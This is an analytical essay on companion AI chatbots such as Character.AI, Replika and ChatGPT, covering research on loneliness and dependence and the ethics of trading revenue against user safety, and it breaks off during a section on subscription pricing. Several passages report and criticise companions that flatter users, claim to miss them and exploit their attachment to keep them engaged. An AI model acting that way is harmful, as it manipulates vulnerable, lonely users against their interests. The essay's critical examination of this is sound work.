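# Ethical engineering obligations of companion AI firms, and whether profit can be reconciled with safe design

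## What companion AI products are and what they do to their users

A companion AI is a chatbot that a firm designs or markets for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Its software is close to that of any other chatbot, but users return to the same character, which keeps a name, a manner and some record of what they told it before. The idea predates the current generation of AI. Cleverbot launched in 2008, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the longest-standing companion apps.

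People use three kinds of product as AI companions. Single-companion apps, of which Replika is the best known, give each user one partner to name and shape over months. Character platforms such as Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer a large catalogue of characters, many of them written by other users, so one person may talk to a fictional hero, a boyfriend and a make-believe therapist in one evening. The third kind is general assistants, above all ChatGPT, which some people use as a stand-in for a friend although OpenAI did not design it for that.

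Good user numbers are scarce because most of these firms are private and they count users differently. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued Character.AI in January, said it had over 20 million monthly active users. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports roughly 21 million accounts in the United States, including over 2 million held by minors, though an account can sit unused for years. The platform is still running. According to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer won it with a bid of over $32 million, but a judge has yet to approve the sale. MiniMax, which makes Talkie, reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users across all its products for the first nine months of 2025. For Replika, there is only an estimate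 of about 2 million monthly users from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. De Freitas and colleagues reported 4 million active users for Chai in 2024.

ChatGPT is far larger, with over 400 million weekly users in March 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI has released its first research*. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. But even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, and 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support within the past year, with 4%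 doing so daily. Most of that use (68%) was on general-purpose assistants, and only 5% was on products made for companionship. A firm that never set out to sell a companion may well have more companion users than one that did.

### How a companion is built

De Freitas and colleagues built an AI companion called Jessie for their experiments, and their description of it is a fair guide to the commercial products.

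The core of a companion app is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. On its own, the model has no fixed character and no information about the user. Its character comes from a persona prompt, an instruction that the app sends with every message. Jessie's early prompt described a creative, very talkative companion who always replies at length. A later one specified caring, friendly replies without too much enthusiasm.

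The model's memory is also text that the app sends. The first version of Jessie sent the model the last 40 messages each time. In the later version, after every ten user messages, the app asked the model to summarise what it had learned about the user in at most 200 words. The app then included that summary in later conversations. The researchers also added a feature that prompted the model to ask whether the user was still there after two minutes without a message.

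The last part of training is tuning on user feedback. People rate replies or choose between two, and the developer trains the model towards the replies they preferred. Developers often use a reward model for this, which is a second model trained to score replies the way people do. A companion firm can also tune on behaviour inside its own app, such as whether the user kept talking, which brings its commercial interest into the training.

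Firms track user behaviour with a few standard measures. *Engagement* is how much a person uses a product, in minutes, messages or sessions. Character.AI's then chief executive said its users averaged 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, which gives 84 minutes for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given time, and *churn* is the share who leave in a given period.

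*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered both times, 108 had stopped using it, so yearly churn in this group was about 25%. They had all been users for over a month at the start, so churn among new sign-ups is probably higher. Users who interacted more intensively at the first survey were more likely to stay (odds ratio 1.95), while naming companionship as their main purpose made no detectable difference. To a firm, then, current engagement would seem to predict retention a year later.

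### Relief from loneliness

The strongest evidence in favour of companions comes from an experiment with a chatbot called Jessie. De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes with the chatbot, with another participant, on YouTube, or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Among people who used the chatbot, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations (the typical spread between people). Talking to a human reduced loneliness about as much (0.24). YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing got lonelier. The chatbot and human groups were small, with 54 and 46 people, because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, most of them over one confusing check question. The results held when the researchers included everyone they had excluded.

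A second experiment ran for a week to test whether the relief lasts. The 314 people who finished the chatbot condition talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 controls only reported how lonely they felt. An average session reduced loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, or 0.20 SD, and the effect did not wear off after the first day, but it did not accumulate either. Loneliness fell by about one point a day among the chatbot users and by about 1.4 points among the controls. Since each session removed about six points but the daily decline was only about one, most of the loneliness must have returned by the next day. More people dropped out of the chatbot condition (23% against 14%), though a reanalysis that matched participants on demographics gave similar results.

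The most useful experiment for designers varied the chatbot itself. All 1,381 participants talked to the same underlying model, GPT-4, under different prompts and labels. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant that avoided emotional responses reduced it by 2.1, and a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Because asking people about loneliness beforehand could reveal what the study is about, a final experiment with 713 people asked only afterwards. The companion group was still 11 points less lonely than the controls.

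So the short-term effect looks causal, but it is modest, and researchers measured it over a week at most, in paid participants they had not selected for loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to companions, describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. However, the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions.

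### A month of daily use

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. The platform study, *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search nearly 40 million real-world interactions for signs of empathy, affection or support. OpenAI's summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the vast majority of conversations had no such signs. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group among the heaviest users of voice mode, who were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. An average over all users could easily hide effects on that group.

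The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. The differences were small and mixed. Personal conversation left people slightly lonelier than open-ended chat did (by 0.03 on a four-point scale) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 on a five-point scale). Both voices had slightly better results than text for the same amount of use, but the advantage faded with longer use.

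People usually quote this trial's finding that participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone going through a bad month may both talk longer and feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than using no chatbot. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, a fifteenth of what Character.AI's chief executive reported for his own users.

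Kirk and colleagues went further by randomising the chatbot's warmth. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, using a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. More relationship-seeking replies had more humour, simulated feeling and self-disclosure, while less relationship-seeking ones were more formal. The researchers had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

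In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no measurable gain in emotional health (0.00 SD) or social health (0.04 SD, indistinguishable from zero). People who spent the month on personal topics had marginally worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than people who had talked politics with the same models.

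The researchers also found that about 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they take as an early signal of dependency. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one extra for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional conversation. The pattern is based on questionnaire ratings and falls well short of a clinical diagnosis, but the comparison between chatbots rests on random assignment, unlike most claims about dependence on companions.

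### Less time with other people

None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than about a month. The evidence over longer periods is observational and less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found in a September 2026 study of Character.AI users that those who stayed more engaged over the year reported less time with other people in person, and that those with less in-person time reported lower well-being. The links are weak. Being one standard deviation more engaged at follow-up was associated, through reduced human contact, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

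The study's main weakness is that it cannot establish the order of events. The researchers measured human contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the well-being it is supposed to explain. People whose social lives had shrunk for some other reason, such as a move or a breakup, might have turned to Character.AI afterwards, and the data would look the same. The sample is also a weakness, since 62.9% of the original 1,182 participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform, and the heaviest users were among the less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only for differences they could observe. Causation may run both ways. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people took up a companion because they were lonely, and continued use then deepened their disconnection from others.

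Taking the chatbot away is a cleaner test for displacement. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for 14 days and half for a single day as a control group. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change.

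This evidence is causal, but it applies only indirectly to companions, since 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Their comments suggest the effect arose because people who could no longer ask the chatbot for a recipe or an idea asked a relative or a colleague instead. Giving up a companion might help even more, or it might do the reverse for someone whose companion is most of their social life, at least for the first weeks. The participants had all agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which very attached users might refuse to do. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group finishing compared with 74% of the controls.

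### Rare and severe harm

These are all average effects, but the gravest allegations against companion firms concern individuals. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports lawsuits by families who say their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the platform. The lawsuits do not establish that the platform caused these harms, but the trials cannot rule it out. They were too small to do so, and both Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues enrolled only adults. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants throughout.

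Even if none of the 2,028 people in the British trial had come to serious harm, the true monthly rate could still be as high as three in 2,028, or about one in 700, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Among 20 million monthly users, that would be nearly 30,000 people. The real rate may be far lower, but nobody has measured it. A product could have an average effect of zero while comforting many users a little and seriously endangering a few.

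### What a designer can assume

Designers can assume that a warm, attentive companion makes people feel less lonely for a while, in large part because they feel heard. They don't have comparable grounds for telling users or investors that it reduces loneliness over months.

Firms can also safely assume that warmth creates attachment whether or not it does the user any good. In the British trial, a moderate level of relationship-seeking was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship. The typical model released in 2025 was already not far below that level. More warmth made the chatbot less appealing, so commercial interest sets some limit, but a firm that tunes for engagement would stop at the setting that produces the most attachment. A team that compares two versions on a single session will overrate the warmer one, and needs at least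 several weeks of data to see the gap between them close.

Heavy use calls for more cautious assumptions. Studies mostly link it to more loneliness and less human contact, but they can't show which causes which. The 14-day experiment makes it more plausible that companion use displaces human contact. I would not treat this evidence as proof of harm, but it also doesn't support assuming that the product is serving someone well if they use it for 80 minutes a day. Companion firms are in the best position to find out. They could randomly assign some consenting adults to a lower daily limit for a few months, and ask both them and a comparison group how lonely they are and how often they see other people.

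## What a firm owes its users, and whether safety must come before revenue

A warm companion creates attachment, which keeps users coming back, and nobody has measured how often the product seriously harms someone. So a companion firm will eventually have to decide whether to offer a feature that earns more money but hurts a few people. The usual advice is to put safety first. This may mean that safety always outranks revenue regardless of the amounts, that safety sets limits within which a firm is free to seek profit, or only that safety is one of several interests the firm should weigh.

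Suppose a firm has one million users and earns $20 a year from each. A new feature would raise revenue by 5 percent and harm 1 user in 10,000. The firm would gain $1 million a year and harm 100 people, or $10,000 for each person harmed. That last figure would be the same for a firm of any size, because it is 500 times the yearly revenue per user.

If safety always outranks revenue, a firm must drop any feature that makes its product less safe, even if the feature would raise revenue by 50 percent or harm only 1 user in 10 million. The firm could consider revenue only when choosing between equally safe designs. Since every AI companion carries some risk, and a firm can nearly always spend more to make its product a little safer, a firm that followed this rule literally would have to close.

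If safety is one interest among several, whether it comes before revenue depends on the monetary value placed on the harm. In *Move fast and break people*, an article on Character.AI, Bakir and McStay (2025) call for frameworks that "balance innovation with user safety". They want more protection for vulnerable users, but a manager could read the phrase as permission to weigh harm against revenue. If a feature earned $10,000 for each user it harmed, and the harm was a few bad evenings, the firm might value that harm at less than $10,000 and go ahead. US regulators value a prevented death at over $10 million, so one death in every thousand cases of harm would be enough to stop it. With high enough revenue per user, though, the calculation would favour the feature again despite the deaths.

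If safety sets limits, the firm has to ask how the feature makes money, how bad the harm is, whether the firm can reduce it, and whether the people at risk know about it and get something in return. The firm can't answer these questions from the $1 million figure, and it may reach different decisions about two features with identical numbers. The first might give the companion a better memory. People pay more because they like it, but a few become distressed when the companion brings up something painful. The firm could warn users, let them delete memories, and release it. The second feature tells absent users that their companion misses them, and it earns money by making attached people feel guilty. The firm could not release that feature even if it harmed only 1 user in 100,000.

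### Engineers' duty to the public

Engineers already have written rules that put safety first. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* begins with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and lists the duty to serve an employer as a faithful agent fourth. If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The *Code of Ethics* of IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, uses the same words, and IEEE members also promise to disclose dangers promptly. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) makes the public good the paramount consideration.

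For companions, the reasoning behind these codes would run as follows:

1. People whose specialist work can endanger others, who have no means of checking it, must put those others' safety before their employer's interests.
2. The staff who build companions do work of this kind.
3. So they must put users' safety before their employer's revenue.

The second premise is hard to dispute because a user cannot read the persona prompt or find out what the training rewarded. The user also sees only one conversation, while the firm can see millions.

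The conclusion is less strict than it sounds, because "paramount" has never meant zero risk. Engineers could not build bridges under that standard. ACM asks its members to minimise all harm, repair harm they cause by accident, and have an ethical justification for any intentional harm. They must take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, which describes companion AI rather well, they must reassess it often as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. These are conditions for releasing a risky product, so they are closer to limits on what a firm may do than to a rule that safety always comes first.

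The first premise raises the question of who has to follow the codes. In the United States, engineers who offer their services to the public generally need a state licence, which they can lose, but people who write companion software don't need one. NSPE (2018) reports that Texas became the first state to license software engineers, in 1998, and that a dedicated exam followed in 2013. According to NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams, only 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and the council dropped it.

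ACM's code applies more directly to the people who build companions. Its drafters wanted to put computing staff on a par with doctors and lawyers, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). But a doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise. An ACM committee rules on complaints, and the most a member can lose is membership, which is not required to work on a chatbot.

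Reading the code doesn't seem to change much either. Researchers at North Carolina State University gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and had some of them consider ACM's code first. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others' (NC State, 2018). The scenarios were hypothetical, and some participants may have known the right answer without the code. Still, a firm that only circulates a code of ethics probably won't change its developers' decisions.

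For most staff at companion AI firms, the engineering codes have little more than moral force. That force does not depend on holding a licence, because the duty comes from the ability to endanger people. NSPE notes that its code applies to individuals whatever the form of the business, because real people set policy inside companies. Executives who are engineers therefore cannot use the company's form as an excuse. But relying on individual conscience is a weak safeguard, because it leaves a single developer to resist a conflict of interest that the firm created.

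### Making money from loneliness

A different argument concerns where the money comes from. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, accuses companion firms of exploiting lonely people. Firms have an incentive to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they reveal, and he argues that this rewards firms for keeping the features most likely to cause overuse. The argument can be put like this:

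1. It is wrong to profit by using people's weakness to get them to do what serves you and not them.
2. Loneliness and attachment make it harder for people to walk away.
3. Some companion features earn money by working on that difficulty.
4. So a firm should not use those features, however much they earn.

Claypool quotes Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, as saying in a 2023 podcast that there are "billions of lonely people out here" and calling this "a very, very cool problem". Shazeer wanted to push the technology ahead immediately rather than wait five years for all the problems to be solved. Replika's managers had more specific knowledge, according to a Harvard case study that Claypool cites. The firm's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with their physical or mental health, for instance with bipolar disorder, terminal illness or a divorce. The managers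 considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, mentioned the health and publicity risks if a user in that state came to harm.

These remarks show that the founders knew who their users were, but not that they exploited them, because a firm can serve people's needs without taking advantage of them. Opticians make money from bad eyesight, and few people object, because the glasses work and customers can go elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a companion that relieves loneliness for an evening at a fair price. Claypool, whose organisation campaigns for regulation, accepts that some users may benefit but finds no evidence that the benefit lasts.

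Revenue that depends on users being unable to leave, or on their doing badly, would show exploitation. The best evidence so far is the group in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A firm that earns money from that pattern is profiting from the weakness itself, even if it doesn't intend to. A team that keeps whichever version brings the most people back will find features that exploit this weakness without looking for them.

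*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes users as emotionally dependent when they find it very hard or impossible to part with the technology. Such users are less able to make free and informed decisions, and are open to manipulation. In a human relationship, each person's disappointment, anger or loss of trust can hurt the other, but a chatbot has no feelings that a user could appeal to in this way, so only the user is vulnerable.

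This argument rules out certain ways of earning money, even when nobody can point to an injury, but it does not show that safety outranks revenue in general. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative, as when a rescuer demands a drowning man's house in return for saving him. A firm therefore cannot defend a manipulative feature by saying that its users are happier with the product than without it.

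### Foresight and continuing control

Firms often answer that they cannot know what a chatbot will write next, or what a user will make of it. The philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues challenge this defence in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), where they treat conversations with a companion as a form of fiction. Most users know that the character is not real and play along, much as a reader does with a novel. One woman who had ChatGPT act as her boyfriend told a reporter that she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were.

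The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which readers and later researchers linked to suicides among young men. Goethe chose every word, but after publication he could not change the copies or see which readers it distressed. A video game developer has less control over what happens in each game but can do more about it afterwards. Riot Games, for example, tracks abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends* and intervenes. A companion firm has the least control over the content, because the user writes half of it, so one might expect it to have the least responsibility too.

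Voinea and colleagues conclude the opposite:

1. People are morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and could have taken steps to prevent.
2. Companion firms can foresee the main kinds of harm, because they can monitor conversations at scale and they know what their designs encourage.
3. They keep control after release and can change the product whenever they like.
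4. So they are responsible for foreseeable harm, even if nobody intended it or could have predicted the particular reply.

They add that firms deliberately make the fiction hard to separate from real life. The app looks like an ordinary messaging app, and the character remembers earlier talks, flatters the user, and may say it missed them. Unlike a novel, the exchange has no chapters or ending, and the companion is available at any hour. If a firm's profit depends on blurring the line between fiction and real life, it can't blame the results on user error.

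Shevlin argues in *All too human* that many users sincerely believe their companion has thoughts and feelings, rather than playing along with a fiction. When Replika suspended erotic roleplay in early 2023, one user complained that "the person I knew is gone". Shevlin also cites a study in which two-thirds of respondents at least partly agreed that ChatGPT was conscious. If he is right, the case against the firms is stronger, because these users lack the protection of knowing that it is a game. That case rests on what firms can foresee and control, so it does not depend on the theory that users treat their companions as fiction.

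A more awkward consequence of the second premise is that if responsibility grows with what a firm can see, a firm might prefer not to look. Voinea and colleagues can reply that the standard is what a prudent person could foresee, and that anyone who designs a companion to create attachment can foresee attachment. But looking means that software, and sometimes staff, will read people's most private conversations, whereas ACM asks its members to collect as little personal information as possible. Automated checks for signs of danger are easier to defend than letting firms read everything.

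The paper is also quick to recommend limiting memory and cutting back on first-person language. Those features may help people feel heard, and feeling heard did much to relieve loneliness in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A firm taking reasonable care has to consider what users would lose from a safety measure.

Voinea and colleagues ask firms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm rather than eliminate it entirely, with withdrawal as a last resort. If grave harm keeps recurring despite serious efforts, the firm should ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits and the safer alternatives. The firm's commercial interest in keeping people engaged counts in this assessment only as a reason to distrust its judgement.

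### Standards for a relationship

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, derive a developer's duties from what a good relationship requires. Their first premise is that appropriate human relationships respect four values. The people in them should benefit, at least on balance, and be able to grow, which the paper calls flourishing. They should keep their autonomy, meaning that they act on their own motives and agree freely and with enough information. Where one side depends on the other, the stronger side should show care by attending to the weaker side's needs.

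Their second premise is that a relationship with an AI always has a third party, the developer, who shapes it and can change or end it with little loss to itself. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), a paper by another group of ethicists, makes the same point and adds that the right norms depend on the role the AI fills, such as tutor, mental health provider or girlfriend. A firm that sells a friend invites people to trust it as they would a friend, so it cannot then apply the norms for selling a product like a ringtone.

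Manzini and colleagues conclude that when people rely on an AI for basic needs such as love and company, its developer plausibly has duties beyond those it owes to shareholders. At a minimum, the developer should not design for emotional dependence, should test whether dependence arises anyway, and should reduce the harm to users if it ends the service. Developers who lack the competence to meet such needs should bring in experts or stay out of the field.

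The weak point is the step from human relationships to products. A chatbot cannot care for anyone, as the paper concedes, and some people choose one because it is not human. Friends also flatter each other, and lovers become dependent, without doing anything wrong. The analogy still applies to the developers, who are human and sell the flattery to millions of people at once. It gives less support to claims about users' flourishing. Manzini and colleagues worry that a companion with no needs or opinions of its own will leave people unused to friction, and that firms will serve the wishes people act on rather than those they would endorse after reflection. They may be right, but a firm has no obvious authority to decide how an adult should grow.

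In an earlier book chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) note that users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an AI would be. They therefore define only what makes a relationship inappropriate and leave the rest to the user. Setting minimum requirements and leaving users free beyond them is another form of the middle version of the claim.

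### The duty of loyalty

Lawyers use the term "fiduciary" for the stronger party in a relationship where one side knows a great deal about the other and asks for trust. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that this concept should extend to online firms. Doctors and lawyers present themselves as trustworthy and learn their clients' secrets, and clients cannot check how those secrets are used. The law therefore holds these professionals to duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argues that online firms are in a similar position towards their users and should have similar, though narrower, duties. He accepts that firms may make money from what they know about their users, but argues that they may not use it to betray or manipulate them.

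In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty. It would bar a firm that people trust with their data and online experience from processing that data or designing its tools in ways that conflict with their best interests. Because the duty covers design as well as privacy, it would also apply to how a companion AI behaves.

Balkin was thinking mainly of search engines and social networks, where it is a stretch to say that users have placed themselves in anyone's care. The concept fits companions better, because users tell them things they tell nobody else, and the firms invite them to. The first lines of Replika's website, which Claypool quotes, promise a companion "who cares" and is "Always on your side", and a loyal adviser promises much the same.

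A duty of loyalty allows a professional to profit, but not at the client's expense, and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Lawyers, for example, charge fees, some by the hour despite the temptation to work slowly. A companion firm under such a duty could charge for its service, but it could not use what a woman has said about her divorce to choose the message most likely to stop her cancelling.

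In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against giving firms a duty of loyalty to their users. Most large American technology firms are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a firm earns money by holding people's attention, what is best for users will often be bad for shareholders, and directors cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen suspected that in practice the duty to users would shrink until it no longer threatened the business, while making the firms look respectable and distracting lawmakers from deeper reforms, such as breaking up monopolies.

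Balkin answered that directors owe shareholders the profits a firm can make lawfully. If the law imposed a duty to users, directors who followed it would not be cheating shareholders, just as they don't cheat them when the firm pays to keep water clean. Even without such a law, American courts give directors wide discretion over what serves the company in the long run, and some corporate forms give them more. The legal conflict is therefore smaller than it looks, but the commercial conflict remains. A firm that earns most of its revenue by acting against its users will not keep a promise of loyalty to them unless it changes how it makes money.

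### The case for profit

Khan and Pozen take shareholders' claims as a legal fact. The economist Milton Friedman defended those claims on moral grounds in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that executives work for the owners. If they spend the firm's money on a social cause, they are in effect taxing the owners, and often customers and workers too, and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected them to do so. In his view, people who want to support a cause can use their own money, and governments can pass laws.

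Friedman would have had trouble defending everything companion firms do, because he wanted executives to follow the basic rules of society, in both law and ethical custom, and firms to compete "without deception or fraud". A firm breaks this rule if it tells lonely people, without evidence, that its product will cure their loneliness over months. It is less clear whether a character's message claiming to have missed the user breaks it too. The message may deceive nobody if users take it as fiction, but it deceives some of them if Shevlin is right about how many take such words literally.

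Avoiding harm to customers is also different from charity. Friedman objected to executives who spend other people's money on outside causes. Making a product safe is part of producing it, and shareholders have no claim to money that a firm could earn only by wronging someone. His argument could then apply only to an honest, legal feature that harms a few users, such as 1 in 10,000. He would probably have left that to lawmakers and the courts, which is reasonable only where they know as much about the product as the firm does.

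Joseph Heath, a philosopher who shares much of Friedman's respect for markets, addresses that gap. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) he asks why society lets firms pursue profit. He answers that competition for profit tends to lead to an efficient use of resources, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. That holds only under certain conditions. Buyers must know what they are getting, for example, and the costs must fall on the people in the deal. Where a condition fails, economists speak of a market failure, and profit is no longer a sign that the firm has done anything useful. Law can't correct every failure, so Heath concludes that firms have a moral duty not to take advantage of those that remain.

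Companions have at least two failures of this kind. The firm may know that a feature harms 1 user in 10,000, but the user doesn't. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as a partner or a child who sees less of the user. On Heath's view, a firm could earn its 5 percent from people who understood the risk and still wanted the feature, but not by keeping quiet about the risk.

A third problem is harder to account for because a companion changes what its users want, whereas standard economics takes wants as given and asks how well the market satisfies them. If a month of use makes someone want more of a product they enjoy less, their continued payment is poor evidence that they are better off. Heath's argument extends naturally to this case, because the reason for tolerating profit no longer applies, but it needs an account of when a want is the user's own. The work on autonomy by Manzini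 and colleagues supplies part of that account.

### Choice, lost benefits and rivals

Some people resist strict duties for reasons unrelated to shareholders' interests. Many users would say that whom or what they love is nobody else's business. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who prefers her companion to a man because it comes without family, children or baggage. Adults are entitled to make such choices even if others find them sad.

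This is a good objection to a firm that would ban romance or lock adults out after an hour for their own good. It doesn't justify manipulation, which interferes with the choice the objection is meant to protect. Consent is also complicated because users accept the terms on the first day, when they feel nothing for the character, and become attached weeks later. Respecting their choice would mean asking again, and making it as easy to say no in the third month as it was at the start.

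Caution can also deprive users of benefits. Shevlin expects companions to have significant benefits if firms develop them responsibly, including relief from loneliness and help with past traumas. Claypool mentions a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. If that figure were right and applied to all users, it would mean 300 people in every 10,000, compared with the one whom the feature harms. The survey can't establish this, because it had no comparison group and relied on users' own explanations. But nobody can rule out that withdrawing a companion would lead to deaths. This is a serious problem for the view that safety always outranks revenue, because that rule gives no answer when either choice may endanger users.

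Firms sometimes take this point too far. The benefits of a companion as a whole do not justify each feature in it. If the product would comfort people just as well without the message that makes them feel guilty, the comfort does not justify the message. The firm also cannot use revenue to measure benefit, since a feature may sell because it helps people or because it hooks them.

A careful firm also has many rivals. Claypool cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted at least 337 companion apps earning money worldwide, over a third of them released in 2025. If the careful firm gives up the feature, its users may move to a careless one, and then the firm would lose money while the same 100 people still came to harm.

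The prediction that users will go to less careful rivals may be right for new users, who can try five apps in an evening. It is less convincing for existing users, because a rival's app lacks the character they are attached to and its memory of them. Even where the prediction is right, it is a weak excuse, just as a pharmacist may not sell opioids without a prescription merely because the shop next door does. Still, one firm's restraint can achieve little when the others don't share it, so a firm that cites competition should welcome rules that bind everyone. If it lobbies against them, it shows that competition was not the real obstacle. Heath counts opposing such rules among the things firms should not do.

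### How strict the limits are

The arguments best support the middle version. No engineering code or philosophical argument considered here requires zero harm, and the possible benefits to users count against any rule that would. Simply weighing revenue against harm fails because the firm gets the revenue, while the harm falls on a user who has not agreed to the exchange and usually doesn't know about it. Even Friedman and Heath, who think well of profit, would not let a firm justify a deception by the revenue it brings in.

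In rough terms, a companion AI firm should not earn money by deceiving users or by using their attachment against them. It should look for and reduce serious harms that a prudent person would expect. Users should know about any risk that remains, and the benefits to them should justify it without counting revenue. If the firm can't reduce the risk to that level, it should withdraw the feature or, in the worst case, the product. Within these limits, it may charge what people will pay.

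The word "reasonable" still leaves room for a firm to put revenue first. Adding safety measures and giving up profitable features both cost money, and the firm could call any such cost unreasonable. The same problem arises in British workplace safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer need not take a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under this test, the firm may consider cost but must give safety more weight, and that weight can increase with the severity of the harm. A companion firm could refuse to spend $1 million a year to spare one person a bad evening, but not to prevent a suicide.

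The firm would first have to find out that the feature harms 1 user in 10,000. In a trial with 10,000 users, there is a 37% chance that the feature would harm nobody. The firm would need to test about 30,000 users without a single case to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than 1 in 10,000. It would need even more users if the same harm also happens to people who don't have the feature, as distress and suicidal thoughts do. The firm would also have to decide to look for the harm, while its billing software would record the extra revenue automatically.

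## Choosing how the product earns money

The extra revenue from a feature depends on how the firm charges. A message that keeps a user talking for another half hour earns money for a firm that shows advertisements but costs money for one that charges a flat monthly fee. Firms usually choose how to charge before they have many users, and that choice then shapes what managers ask every team to improve.

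### What a user is worth

Subscription businesses often judge a feature by its effect on lifetime value, which is the total margin a firm expects from one user before that user leaves. Margin here means what the user pays in a month minus what it costs to serve them. If the same share of users leaves every month, the formula is simple:

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

At 10% monthly churn, 90 of every 100 users remain after one month, 81 after two, and so on. Adding up the months gives an average stay of ten months, or one divided by the churn rate. The dollar figures in this part are invented for illustration. A user who brings in a margin of $10 a month is worth $100 at 10% churn and $125 at 8% churn, where the average stay is 12.5 months.

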